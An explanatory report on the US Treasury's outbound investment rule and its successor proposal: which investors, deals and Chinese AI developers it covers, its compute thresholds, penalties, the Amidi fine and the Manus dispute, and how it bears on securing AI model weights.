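# The US Outbound Investment Rule's AI Provisions and the Security of Model Weights

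## What the outbound rule is and what it means to secure model weights

The outbound investment rule is a set of US Treasury regulations (31 CFR Part 850) that limits American investment in certain Chinese technology companies. It has been in force since 2 January 2025 and covers semiconductors, quantum technology and artificial intelligence. It bans American investment in some Chinese AI developers, requires investors to report deals with certain others, and does neither for the rest. Treasury proposed a much stricter successor on 22 October 2026.

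Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Securing them means stopping people from copying or using them without the owner's permission. Different specialists usually handle the outbound rule and weight security, because the rule concerns investment while weight security mostly involves computers and staff. The subjects overlap because the Chinese developers that the rule tries to cut off from American money are also among the companies that would gain most from a copy of a leading American model.

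### Model weights and the cost of copying them

A language model turns text into numbers and puts those numbers through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. During training, a program has the model predict the next fragment of a word (a "token") in some text, compares the prediction with the real token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across trillions of tokens. By the end, the weights hold most of what the developer paid for. Anyone with a copy, suitable chips and fairly standard software can run the model or train it further, for instance to make it stop refusing dangerous requests.

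Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, written as a power of ten because the totals are enormous. For the most common designs, a good approximation is six operations per weight per token. A model with 300 billion weights that trains on 5.5 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5.5 × 10^12), or about 10^25 operations. (Part 850 uses that same figure as one of its dividing lines.)

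A run of 10^25 operations would cost roughly $14 million in chip rental. This assumes that an AI chip rents for $2 an hour and manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for the chips that were standard when Treasury wrote the rule. At that speed, the run would take about 7 million chip-hours, or a month on 10,000 chips. A run fifty times larger would cost about $700 million on the same assumptions. Neither figure includes salaries, data or the failed experiments that came first.

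Copying the weights costs far less than training the model. At two bytes per weight, the 300-billion-weight model is a 600-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 80 minutes to transfer over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. A thief also avoids paying for staff and failed experiments.

Unlike most industrial theft, theft of model weights leaves the owner with the original, so nothing visibly goes missing. The owner also can't get the copy back, see who is using it, or cut them off. But the copy doesn't include the training methods or the people who would build the next model, and it loses value as newer models come out. Running it for many users also takes a lot of chips.

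Securing model weights means preventing outside hackers from stealing them, employees from taking copies, cloud providers or business partners from leaking them, and anyone from running the model on the owner's machines without permission. This only makes sense for models whose owners keep the weights private, because some developers publish their weights for anyone to download.

Distillation is different from stealing weights, though people often mention the two together. It means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other model's abilities. A company can do this by sending many questions to a rival's public service and training on the answers. The result is a new model with its own weights. The rival's weights never leave its servers, so even perfect weight security would not prevent distillation.

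### Foreign money in, technology out, American money out

The United States has three kinds of control relevant to AI and China, and they stop different things. As an illustration, a developer in Beijing might want the model weights that a developer in San Francisco keeps private.

If the Beijing company tried to buy the San Francisco company, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, could review the deal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), CFIUS reviews a small subset of foreign investments, mainly mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreigner control of a US business. A 2018 law strengthened its powers over investments in US firms that work with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The CFIUS statute, published by GovInfo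 as *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*, defines "control" broadly as the power to decide important matters at a company, whether or not anyone uses that power. Control matters for the security of weights because an owner can usually get access to what the company owns.

Export controls apply when someone in the United States sends a controlled item abroad, such as an advanced chip, a machine for making chips, or technical information. They can in principle cover files as well as physical objects.

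If a New York venture capital fund buys 10% of the Beijing developer, CFIUS has nothing to review, because no foreigner has acquired anything in the United States. If the fund sends only money, there is no export to license either. The outbound rule fills this gap. Members of Congress tried to fill it in 2018, but according to the Congressional Research Service, after pressure from business, lawmakers and officials weakened or dropped the outbound provisions and reformed export controls instead. *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), the U.S. Department of the Treasury's advance notice that opened the present rulemaking, stated that existing tools still did not deal adequately with the risks from such investments.

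The San Francisco developer has no part in the New York fund's deal. The legal duty falls on the investor, and the Beijing company's work triggers it. The 2025 statute behind the programme also regulates the investor. Under the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on investments*, the Treasury Secretary may prohibit a "United States person" from knowingly making certain investments. Nothing in this arrangement requires an American AI company to secure its weights, vet its staff or report a break-in.

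An American developer does come under the rule when it acts as an investor itself, for example by forming a joint venture with a Chinese AI company. But a contract that transfers technology without an investment is generally outside the rule. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* (2024) states that technology licensing, consulting and procurement contracts fall outside the programme if they don't meet the definition of a covered transaction (an investment of a listed type), unless someone undertakes them to evade the rule. So if the San Francisco company sold the Beijing company a licence to run its model, with no equity or joint venture involved, the outbound rule ordinarily wouldn't apply, which suggests that it wasn't meant to protect American models. Any legal obstacle to the sale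 would most likely come from export controls.

### From executive order to statute

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury asked for public comment on the outline of a programme the same day. According to Treasury, it issued full draft regulations on 21 June 2024 and a final rule on 28 October 2024, and the rule took effect on 2 January 2025. The order applied only to China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

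Biden issued the order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict transactions after declaring a national emergency. This is a somewhat fragile basis for a permanent programme, because an emergency lapses unless the president renews it every year, and a later president can revoke the order.

Congress gave the programme a statutory basis with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025, or COINS Act, which President Donald Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act keeps the division between banned deals and reportable ones. It extends the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the list of technologies. It expires seven years after enactment. Congress left most of the detail to Treasury, which got 450 days to write new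 regulations, according to White & Case's *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes*.

Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026, and comments close on 7 December. The biggest change for AI, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), is a flat ban on investing in covered companies that develop any AI system, which the proposal calls a "super intelligence system". The regulations would form a new Part 851, and the statutory deadline for a final rule is 13 March 2027, as Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) reports. Part 850 governs until a final rule takes effect.

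### The threat behind the rule, and whether theft is part of it

In the executive order *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, Biden (2023) found that countries of concern have long-term strategies to advance technologies critical to their military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber-enabled capabilities. They also remove the barriers between civilian and military industry, so that commercial progress contributes to military progress. American investors give companies in these countries money and "intangible benefits" such as managerial help and contacts. Some American investments may therefore speed up the development of technologies that those countries will use against the United States. The order's examples of the danger are more sophisticated weapons and the breaking of cryptographic codes.

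In its 2023 notice, the U.S. Department of the Treasury argued that the Chinese government seeks to direct companies to obtain technologies for national security purposes and to compel them to share what they have with the military and security services. On this view, an investor who backs a purely commercial Chinese company, such as a chatbot developer, may also be helping the military, whatever the investor or the company intends.

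The order does not mention theft, espionage or model weights. The closest it comes is a clause in which Biden accused countries of concern of "acquiring and diverting the world's cutting-edge technologies" for military dominance. Stealing weights would count as acquiring technology, but the clause is background on how these countries build up their militaries, and the remedy that follows is a limit on investment.

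Later documents state a similar purpose. In the COINS Act's statement of purpose, Congress declared that the president should stop countries of concern "from exploiting United States capital" to undermine US security (reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*, 2025). The background section of the October proposal, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), repeats that purpose. In describing the proposal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also spoke of keeping adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" (quoted in Stan, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*, 2026).

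Some members of Congress have worried since 2016 that American companies that invest in China end up handing over technology and know-how, and the Congressional Research Service lists this among the reasons for regulating outbound investment. Chinese policies require foreign firms to localise production and transfer technology to Chinese firms in order to sell or operate there. Investment can therefore leak American technology, but this is not theft, because the American company agrees to the transfer, if reluctantly. Supporters of the rule also tend to treat capital and technology transfer as separate problems. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) quotes Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, as saying that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can".

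The order's reporting requirements are further evidence of what its drafters had in mind. Biden told Treasury to assess, at least once a year where practicable, how well the measures address the threat, how far countries of concern have advanced in the listed technologies, and where capital is flowing. The requirements don't cover the theft of American models, though a stolen model might eventually show up in such a report as unexplained Chinese progress.

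The rule might still affect weight security. Regulations often have effects their drafters never wrote down, and the order's list of threats includes cyber-enabled capabilities, which a foreign government would use to break into an American developer's servers. But any protection for weights would be a by-product, and it would need a specific mechanism. A Chinese developer with less money might find it harder to run or build on a stolen model. The rule might stop an American investor with stakes in both a US developer and a Chinese one from carrying information between them. It might also keep an American developer out of a joint venture that would put its weights on Chinese servers. The US government might learn something useful from investors' reports about who is likely to steal weights. The rule could also make weights less secure, if a company that can't raise American money has more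 reason to copy American models.

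## Which investors, deals and companies are covered, and how the rule is enforced

Suppose the New York venture fund from the earlier example offers to buy 10% of the Beijing developer. Whether Part 850 bans the purchase, requires a report or does neither depends on who is investing, what kind of deal it is, who the target is, what the investor knew, and whether an exception applies. The fund has to work this out before it closes the deal, because Treasury doesn't clear investments in advance. The definitions below come from WilmerHale's copy of the regulations, which marks the changes between the 2024 draft and the final rule.

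### The investor

A "US person" is an American citizen or permanent resident, an entity organised under American law (including its foreign branches), or anyone physically in the United States. The term covers an American living in Shanghai, a Chinese citizen who invests while in California, the American subsidiary of a Japanese bank, and the New York fund.

Many investors also own companies abroad, so to stop them from sending money through those companies, Part 850 gives a US person duties over each "controlled foreign entity", a foreign entity of which it is the parent. A US person is the parent if it holds more than 50% of the votes in the entity or on its board, if it is the entity's general partner or managing member, or, for a pooled fund, if it is the investment adviser. An American firm that runs a Cayman fund therefore controls the fund for these purposes, even if nearly all the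 money comes from elsewhere.

An American firm that owns more than 50% of a company is its parent, and a parent counts as holding everything its subsidiary holds. Suppose an American firm owns 60% of a Cayman company, which owns 55% of a Hong Kong company. The American firm's share of the Hong Kong company is 55% rather than 33%, so the Hong Kong company is a controlled foreign entity. The rule multiplies the two percentages only when the American firm owns 50% or less of the Cayman company. If it owns 50%, and the Cayman company owns 80% of the Hong Kong company, the American firm's share is 40% and the Hong Kong company is not a controlled foreign entity. Holding another 15% directly would raise that share to 55% and make it one.

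If a controlled foreign entity makes a deal that its American parent would have to report as its own, the parent must report it. The parent must also take "all reasonable steps" to stop the entity from making a banned deal. In judging whether it did, Treasury considers things like compliance agreements between the two companies, staff training, internal controls and audits, and whether the parent used its rights as a shareholder.

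The rule also restricts Americans who work for foreign investors. A US person with senior authority at, say, a London fund may not "knowingly direct" the fund into a deal that would be banned for an American. The fund can still do the deal if the American takes no part in the decision (including making recommendations), in reviewing, editing or signing the documents, or in negotiating with the target. This duty covers only banned deals, so the American may currently approve an investment that an American investor would only have to report, without notifying Treasury.

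### The deal

A "covered transaction" is one of six types of deal:

- Buying equity, or an interest that could turn into equity, such as convertible debt.
- Lending on terms more typical of a shareholder than a lender, for instance with a share of the profits or the right to appoint directors.
- Converting a contingent interest into equity, if the investor acquired the interest on or after 2 January 2025.
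- Acquiring, leasing or developing operations, land or other assets in China, where the investor knows or plans that this will create a covered company or move an existing Chinese company into a listed activity for the first time.
- Entering a joint venture with a Chinese person or company, anywhere in the world, where the investor knows that the venture will engage in a listed activity or plans for it to do so.
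- Becoming a limited partner (a passive investor) in a foreign fund that will probably invest in Chinese semiconductor, quantum or AI companies, if the fund then makes an investment that would be covered for an American.

The New York fund is buying equity, so its deal is on the list. An American bank's loan to the Beijing developer at ordinary interest would not be on the list, even if the bank took the developer's shares as collateral. But if the developer defaulted and the bank seized the shares, that would normally count as buying equity, unless the developer had pledged them before 2 January 2025 or the bank hadn't known they were shares in a covered company.

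Buying a convertible note is a covered transaction, and converting it may be another, so the investor has to assess each separately. By the time of the conversion, the target may have moved from work that makes an investment reportable to work that makes it prohibited.

Limited partners in American funds aren't on the list because the fund is itself a US person and has the duty to comply. When no American controls a foreign fund, Treasury has nobody else to hold responsible, so the duty falls on the American who invests in it.

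### The target

The main kind of "covered foreign person" is a "person of a country of concern" that engages in a listed activity. China is currently the only country of concern. For AI, the listed activity is developing certain systems, which Part 850 sorts by training compute and intended use.

A company counts as Chinese if it is organised under Chinese law or has its headquarters or principal place of business in China. The principal place of business currently means the place where management directs the company's activities. Chinese citizens and permanent residents also count, unless they are also American citizens or permanent residents. So do the Chinese government, the Communist Party, anyone acting for the government, and any company that the government owns at least half of or whose management it has the power to direct.

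A company with none of these ties still counts as Chinese if Chinese persons together hold at least 50% of its votes, board power or equity. The same test then applies to the companies it owns. If Chinese citizens own half of a Cayman company and the Cayman company owns half of a developer in Singapore, the developer counts as Chinese, although the citizens' economic share of it is only 25%. Under a literal reading, even a start-up in California would count if founders who are Chinese citizens on work visas owned half of it.

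A company from any country can be covered even if it does no listed work itself. It is covered if it has a board seat, a stake or contractual power over management in a covered Chinese business, and either gets more than half of its revenue or net income from such businesses or does more than half of its capital or operating spending through them. Contractual power matters because many Chinese technology groups have an offshore parent that controls the Chinese business by contract instead of owning its shares.

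For example, a Singapore holding company might get 30%, 15% and 10% of its revenue from three Chinese AI developers in which it owns private stakes. The total is 55%, so the holding company is covered. A developer counts toward the total only if it accounts for at least $50,000 a year. A holding company that earned most of its revenue from hotels would also be covered if most of its spending went through an unprofitable AI subsidiary in Beijing. These calculations use the latest audited accounts if there are any, and otherwise unaudited accounts, an independent appraisal or, failing that, a good-faith estimate.

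### What the investor knew

A purchase of shares in a covered company is a covered transaction only if the buyer knows, at the time, that the company is covered. Part 850 defines knowledge broadly to include actual knowledge, awareness of a high probability that the company is covered, and "reason to know". An investor who skips a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" may have had reason to know whatever the inquiry would have revealed.

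Treasury considers what the investor and its lawyers asked the target, what contractual promises they obtained or sought, whether they searched public sources and commercial databases, and whether they deliberately avoided information. Evasive answers and refusals to give a promise are warning signs. If the Beijing developer won't tell the New York fund how it trained its model, the fund can't assume the deal is allowed.

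Under this standard, a fund probably hasn't broken the rule if it asks sensible questions, gets written assurances and finds nothing that contradicts them, even if the developer turns out to have lied. Without any knowledge requirement, investors would be liable for facts that only the target has. They could avoid liability by not asking questions if the rule didn't also require diligence.

An investor that learns only after closing that a deal would have been reportable or banned has 30 days to tell Treasury. It must explain why it didn't know earlier and describe the checks it made. Filing doesn't give the investor immunity, because Treasury can still conclude that it knew before closing.

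### The exceptions

The rule exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares. The exception covers securities traded on any exchange in any country or over the counter, and mutual funds, index funds and exchange-traded funds registered in the United States. So an American pension fund that couldn't buy a private stake in a Chinese AI developer may be able to buy the same company's shares once they trade in Hong Kong. It would lose the exception if it also got a board seat or other rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders, which include a right to buy more shares to avoid dilution and a veto over selling the whole company. Treasury published seven more answers to common questions about the programme on 23 December 2025, and McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP’s publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026) explains what they mean for listed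 shares.

A limited partner's stake in a fund is excepted if the partner has committed no more than $2 million across all of the fund's vehicles. A larger stake is also excepted if the partner has a binding contractual promise that the fund won't use the partner's money for a deal that would be banned or reportable if an American made it. The draft rule offered two versions of this exception, one capped at $1 million and another that would have let some passive partners supply up to half of a fund's assets. The final rule is closer to the stricter version, though the contractual promise lets much larger investors qualify.

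Another exception covers buyouts. A US person may buy a covered company if it acquires every interest that Chinese persons hold and the company is no longer covered afterwards. An American parent may also fund its own foreign subsidiary, provided the money supports work that isn't on the list, or keeps up listed work that the subsidiary was already doing before 2 January 2025. Other exceptions cover:

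- binding capital commitments from before that date;
- derivatives that give no right to the underlying shares;
- shares that a member of a lending syndicate receives after a default, if it didn't run the syndicate;
- shares and options that employees receive as pay;
- certain deals involving countries that Treasury judges to have adequate controls of their own.

Treasury generally left out deals that it thinks give a Chinese company little besides money. The exception for employees fits this pattern less well, since an American engineer who joins a Beijing developer and takes stock options contributes much more than money.

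None of the exceptions applies to the New York fund, which wants a private stake. If the Beijing developer's work is in a banned category, the fund can't buy. If it is in a reportable category, the fund can buy but must then file a notice. If it is in neither, Part 850 doesn't apply.

### Reporting, penalties and forced sales

The investor must file a notice within 30 days after the deal closes. The notice gives the investor's commercial reasons, the price, its stake and board seats, the names of the target's officers and directors, the listed activity, and any end users the investor knows of. The investor must keep the notice and supporting documents, including pitch decks and records of its checks, for ten years. Under the regulations, it may receive no reply except an electronic acknowledgement.

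Unlike CFIUS, where an investor can get a decision from the government, the outbound programme has no case-by-case review, as Latham & Watkins' *US Treasury Dept Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* pointed out about the draft. The closest thing to advance permission is a national-interest exemption, which an investor can request for a transaction it already believes is covered. Treasury weighs the deal's effects on American supply chains, defence production and technological leadership, and may attach conditions. An investor who only wants to know whether a deal is covered can't use this procedure and relies on its lawyers, though Treasury may later disagree with them.

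The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. US Treasury's *Notice on Penalty Inflation Adjustments for Civil Monetary Penalties* raised the fixed amount for 2025, to $377,700 per violation according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025). At that level, twice the transaction value is the greater amount for deals above about $189,000, so a $10 million investment carries a potential fine of $20 million. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

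Treasury can also cancel a deal or force the investor to sell, but only if the deal was prohibited. It can fine an investor for failing to report a permitted deal, but it can't use this power to undo the investment. A forced sale would remove the investor's people from the company, but the company may well keep the money. If the fund bought new shares from the Beijing developer and later sold them to someone else, the developer would still have the fund's money.

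The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* describes the conduct that may break the rule, the department's priorities, and what it considers when deciding whether to impose a fine and how large. An investor that reports its own violation can expect Treasury to take that into account. The disclosure doesn't count as voluntary if someone else has already told Treasury about the conduct, or if it only answers a subpoena.

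### The Amidi penalty

Treasury announced its first fine under the programme on 7 October 2026, 21 months after it began. Amidi, LLC, an American company, had to pay $200,000 for failing to report an investment by a fund it controls in China. Amidi is the parent of the organisation behind Plug and Play Tech Center, a start-up investor. According to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), an account of the department's announcement, the fund invested about $92,478 on 19 April 2025 in Shanghai Qiongche Intelligent Technology, known as Noematrix, which develops AI for robots.

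The fund was allowed to make the deal but had to report it, because systems for controlling robots are one of the reportable kinds of AI under Part 850. The notice was due by 19 May 2025. The fund and the company it invested in were both in China, and the rule applied only because the fund's parent was American.

Amidi's $200,000 fine was more than twice the size of the investment. The maximum fine is either a fixed sum, $377,700 at the 2025 rate, or twice the investment, whichever is greater. Twice Amidi's investment would be about $185,000, so the fixed sum applied, and Amidi paid a little over half of it. For a small deal, the fine for forgetting to file can exceed the value of the stake. A $200,000 fine would be a minor expense for a fund investing $50 million, although its maximum fine would be $100 million. Treasury hasn't yet shown how it would treat a case of that size, or an investment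 that was banned.

### Manus

The best-known dispute over the rule's coverage concerns Manus, an AI agent that browses the web, writes reports and carries out other tasks. Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to ChinaTechNews's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It launched Manus in March 2025. Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, then led a $75 million investment in the company. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) dates the investment to May 2025.

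Treasury was examining Benchmark's ties to Manus by early that month. In the summer, Manus became a Singapore company, closed most of its operations in China and laid off staff there. China Money Network describes the Singapore incorporation as a way around American limits on investing in Chinese AI firms. Rhodium Group reports that Treasury struggled to justify its review after the move.

On the text of Part 850, Butterfly Effect's move to Singapore shouldn't have settled whether the rule covered Benchmark's investment, because coverage depends on the target's status when the investor makes the deal. If the company's managers were running it from Beijing when Benchmark invested, its principal place of business was in China, and a later move wouldn't change that. An offshore parent wouldn't have exempted the deal either if Chinese citizens owned half of that parent.

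Benchmark may have had a better argument that Manus's technology wasn't covered. When a company builds software on somebody else's AI model, Part 850 generally treats it as developing an AI system only if it designs or substantively modifies that model. If Manus only ran on other developers' models, the investment could have been outside the rule even if Manus was entirely Chinese. Treasury hadn't fined Benchmark by October 2026, since the Amidi penalty was its first under the rule.

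Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for about $2 billion. By then Manus had $100 million in annual recurring revenue, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). This was a different kind of deal from Benchmark's, and it would fit the exception for buyouts if Meta bought out every Chinese holder and the remaining business had no covered Chinese operations. American policy is fairly permissive toward such deals because they turn a foreign competitor into an American company.

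The Chinese government objected for the same reason. China's commerce ministry began examining the sale in January 2026, and on 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top economic planning agency, ordered the companies to undo it. ChinaTechNews reports that the order was made on national security grounds. China Money Network describes it as part of an effort to stop American firms from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property. Beijing reversed the sale even though Manus had already moved its legal home and most of its staff out of China.

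Meta cut ties with Manus in June. That month, early investors including HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In August, it announced that it would operate independently again and told some users it would delete data they had generated since the day Meta bought it.

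In October 2026 Manus raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund took part. Manus didn't disclose its valuation, but China Money Network notes earlier reports that it was seeking a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had agreed to pay for the company. Manus plans to hire both in China and abroad.

The American rule stopped neither Benchmark's investment nor Meta's purchase, and Manus has since raised far more than it did in Benchmark's round. If Manus does incorporate in China, an American fund could no longer argue that it isn't a Chinese company, though the fund could still argue that Manus doesn't develop a covered AI system. The case suggests that moving to Singapore is now a less reliable way for a Chinese start-up to attract American buyers. An American investor in such a company has to consider whether Treasury will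 object to the purchase and whether Beijing will block the eventual sale.

### The record so far

In its October proposal, the U.S. Department of the Treasury counted about 100 notices in roughly the first 21 months of the programme, or about five a month. Venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs filed the notices, which covered both semiconductors and AI.

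That count is low and hard to interpret. Americans may be making few such investments, perhaps because the rule deters them, or they may be choosing deals that fall under an exception. Some may not be filing. Treasury evidently suspects that at least some investors are breaking the rule, because it reports monitoring investments that were "either potentially prohibited or not notified". The count also excludes deals that investors dropped because of the ban, which may be the programme's largest effect.

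Outsiders can't check much of this because Treasury generally has to keep the contents of notices confidential. But it can share them with Congress, other American agencies and allied governments, and can publish anonymised data.

### What the 2026 proposal would change

The proposed Part 851 would still have investors classify their own deals, but it would widen most of the definitions. The COINS Act extends coverage beyond China to five more countries. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) predicts that this will have no significant effect on American investment, because sanctions and other laws already restrict dealings with those countries.

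The new "control or direction" test is more important. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Act extends coverage to foreign persons "subject to the direction or control" of entities tied to a listed country. The proposal, as quoted by Rhodium Group, would cover a company if a Chinese person can direct its management "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". Part 850 already has nearly the same wording, but only for companies that the Chinese government directs. For companies under private Chinese control, it mostly relies on the 50% threshold.

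Under the new test, a Singapore developer could be covered if a founder with Chinese citizenship runs it but holds only 20% of the shares. The scope of "or otherwise" is unclear. At its broadest, the phrase might include any foreign company with a Chinese citizen as chief executive, and an investor would have to examine how a company makes decisions as well as who owns it.

The proposal would also widen "principal place of business" to include the place where a company carries out its main business activities, wherever its formal headquarters are. Rhodium Group thinks this is probably meant to prevent a repeat of the Manus dispute. The change would help Treasury apply the rule to a company that keeps its engineers in Beijing and its executives in Singapore. It would help less with a company that moves most of its work out of China, as Manus did, though the control test might still apply.

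The Act also changes the treatment of companies that hold stakes in covered businesses. Skadden notes that it replaces the tests based on shares of revenue, income and spending with one based on direct or indirect 50% ownership, and doubts that the difference will matter much. The ownership test would at least be simpler, since ownership is usually easier to establish than where a group's operating expenses go.

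Americans in senior jobs at foreign firms would have to personally notify Treasury of any reportable deal they knowingly direct, whereas now they only have to stay out of banned ones. Rhodium Group expects this to complicate recusals and describes a worry that foreign firms will come to see American executives as a liability. The change may matter little for AI, because the proposed flat ban would require American executives to stay out of AI deals altogether, leaving them nothing to report.

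The proposal would ban an otherwise reportable deal if the target is on the Pentagon's 1260H list, which names companies that the Defense Department considers Chinese military companies. According to Rhodium Group, the listing of one of the target's affiliates or subsidiaries would be enough. Part 850 already has a similar provision for several other government lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List. Adding the 1260H list matters for semiconductors and other fields where some deals would remain reportable, but in AI the general ban would already cover the developers on the list.

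The proposal also adds new fields of technology. The Act lets Treasury go beyond the five sectors Congress named if it consults congressional committees and takes public comment, and Treasury has used this power to propose covering biotechnology, as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026) reports. The proposal would also extend the investment ban to some hardware for AI data centres, including optical components and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to AI chips. An American fund that invested in Chinese AI developers' suppliers instead of the developers themselves would then have fewer suppliers to choose from.

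The new rule might exempt some small investments. Part 850 has no general minimum, and a deal worth $92,478 led to a fine. According to Wiseman and Tang, the new rule would apply only to investments above $50,000, so smaller deals would be exempt from both the ban and the reporting requirement. In other accounts, the minimum applies only to reporting. In that case, even a $10,000 private stake in a covered AI developer would be illegal. Amidi's investment was above $50,000, so it would not be exempt on either reading.

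Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official whom Wiseman and Tang quote, expects the process to produce a "more enforcement-minded" programme. The U.S. Department of the Treasury proposes to keep applying the old rule, Part 850, to whatever happened while it was in force, including deals that closed before the new rule takes effect.

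## How the rule sorts AI developers by training compute and end use

Once the New York fund has established that the Beijing developer is Chinese and that no exception applies, the outcome depends on how much computation the developer used to train its models and what it intends them to do. If even one of the developer's systems falls in a banned category, the fund can't invest, however small a part of the business that system is. Some commenters asked for a minimum level of activity below which the rule wouldn't cover a company. The U.S. Department of the Treasury refused, partly because nobody could confine an investor's help to the harmless parts of a company.

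### What counts as an AI system

Part 850 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment, for objectives that people set. The system must take in data, turn it into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to reach its conclusions. The definition also includes any software, hardware or tool that runs even partly on such a system, so it covers an email program with a spam filter as well as the filter itself.

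Treasury took the core of this definition from Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Commenters objected that it would cover companies that merely use AI, and one asked Treasury to leave out medical systems. Treasury kept the definition broad but limited the rule to AI systems that fall into one of the listed categories and that the company "develops," a term the rule defines separately.

### The banned and reportable categories

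| Basis | Investment banned | Investment reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use | The developer designed the system exclusively for such a use, or intends it for one | The developer designed the system for such a use, but not exclusively, and doesn't intend it for one |
| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control | No ban on this basis | The developer intends the system for one of these uses |
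| Training compute, any data | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^23 operations, up to 10^25 |
| Training compute, primarily biological sequence data | More than 10^24 operations | More than 10^23 operations, up to 10^24 |

If a system falls under both a ban and a reporting duty, the ban applies. A system that meets none of these descriptions is outside the rule. The military uses include targeting, combat simulation, logistics and the design of weapons, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones.

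Digital forensics tools recover evidence from phones and computers, and penetration testing tools break into a network to find its weaknesses, normally at the owner's request. Several commenters wanted Treasury to separate offensive cybersecurity tools from defensive ones, but the category still includes both. Others asked it to exempt cars and medical robots. Treasury acknowledged that the robot category would include some civilian products but kept it because it wanted to know about investments in technology with both civilian and military uses.

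Biological sequence data includes DNA and protein sequences. An American can't invest in a company that uses 2 × 10^24 operations to train a model mostly on protein sequences, but can invest in one that uses the same amount to train a chatbot, as long as they report the deal. Part 850 doesn't specify what share of the training data must be biological sequences for it to count as "primarily" biological.

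For the general ban, Treasury's draft offered thresholds of 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Several commenters asked for 10^26, the figure in Biden's AI order, but Treasury chose 10^25. For reporting, it offered 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 and chose the lowest after considering how many known Chinese models the rule would cover. At the chip prices assumed earlier, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, so the reporting requirement covers some quite small developers. Treasury must review the compute thresholds periodically and can change them by public notice, though it has said it wouldn't expect to apply a change to earlier deals.

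### "Designed", "exclusively" and "intended"

A developer has "designed" a system for a use if it had that use in mind while developing it. A system is "intended" for a use if the developer means it to be used that way, even if that wasn't the original plan. Suppose a Shanghai company builds image-recognition software for surveying crops and later decides to offer it to the army for finding targets. The company didn't design the software for military use, but it now intends that use, so an American can't invest.

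The word "exclusively" appears only in the ban. Investment is banned if a company designed its software solely for targeting. Software designed for both farmers and the army isn't exclusively military, but investment is still banned if the company intends to sell it to the army. The reportable military category therefore seems to be narrow. It would fit a company that designed its software partly for the army, lost the contract, and now intends to sell only to farmers.

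The end-use test depends on the developer's intention. If the army downloads a published model and uses it for targeting without the developer's involvement, the test's text doesn't appear to cover the developer. One commenter proposed replacing "designed to be used" with "may be used", which would have made nearly every general-purpose language model reportable. Treasury didn't adopt the proposal.

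To help investors judge what a developer intends its AI system to be used for, the U.S. Department of the Treasury suggested evidence they might consider: who funds the company, who its customers are, how it has customised the model, how it tests the model and what data it trains on. The draft rule had seemed to treat any system with image recognition, location tracking or text mining as a surveillance system, and commenters pointed out that many ordinary products have these features. The final rule lists them only as examples of features that could contribute to mass surveillance, so having one doesn't settle what a system is intended for.

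The compute thresholds sometimes make it unnecessary to investigate end use. For example, an investor in a company that trained a chatbot with 2 × 10^25 operations doesn't need to ask about military use, because the rule bans the deal based on training compute alone.

### What it means to develop a system

To "develop" a system means to do any work before serial production, such as research, design, building and testing prototypes, or "substantive modification". Treasury added "substantive" in the final rule. Changes count if they improve or repurpose what a product can do or affect its security features. Treasury's example is removing the safeguards from another company's AI model. Routine maintenance of someone else's product doesn't count.

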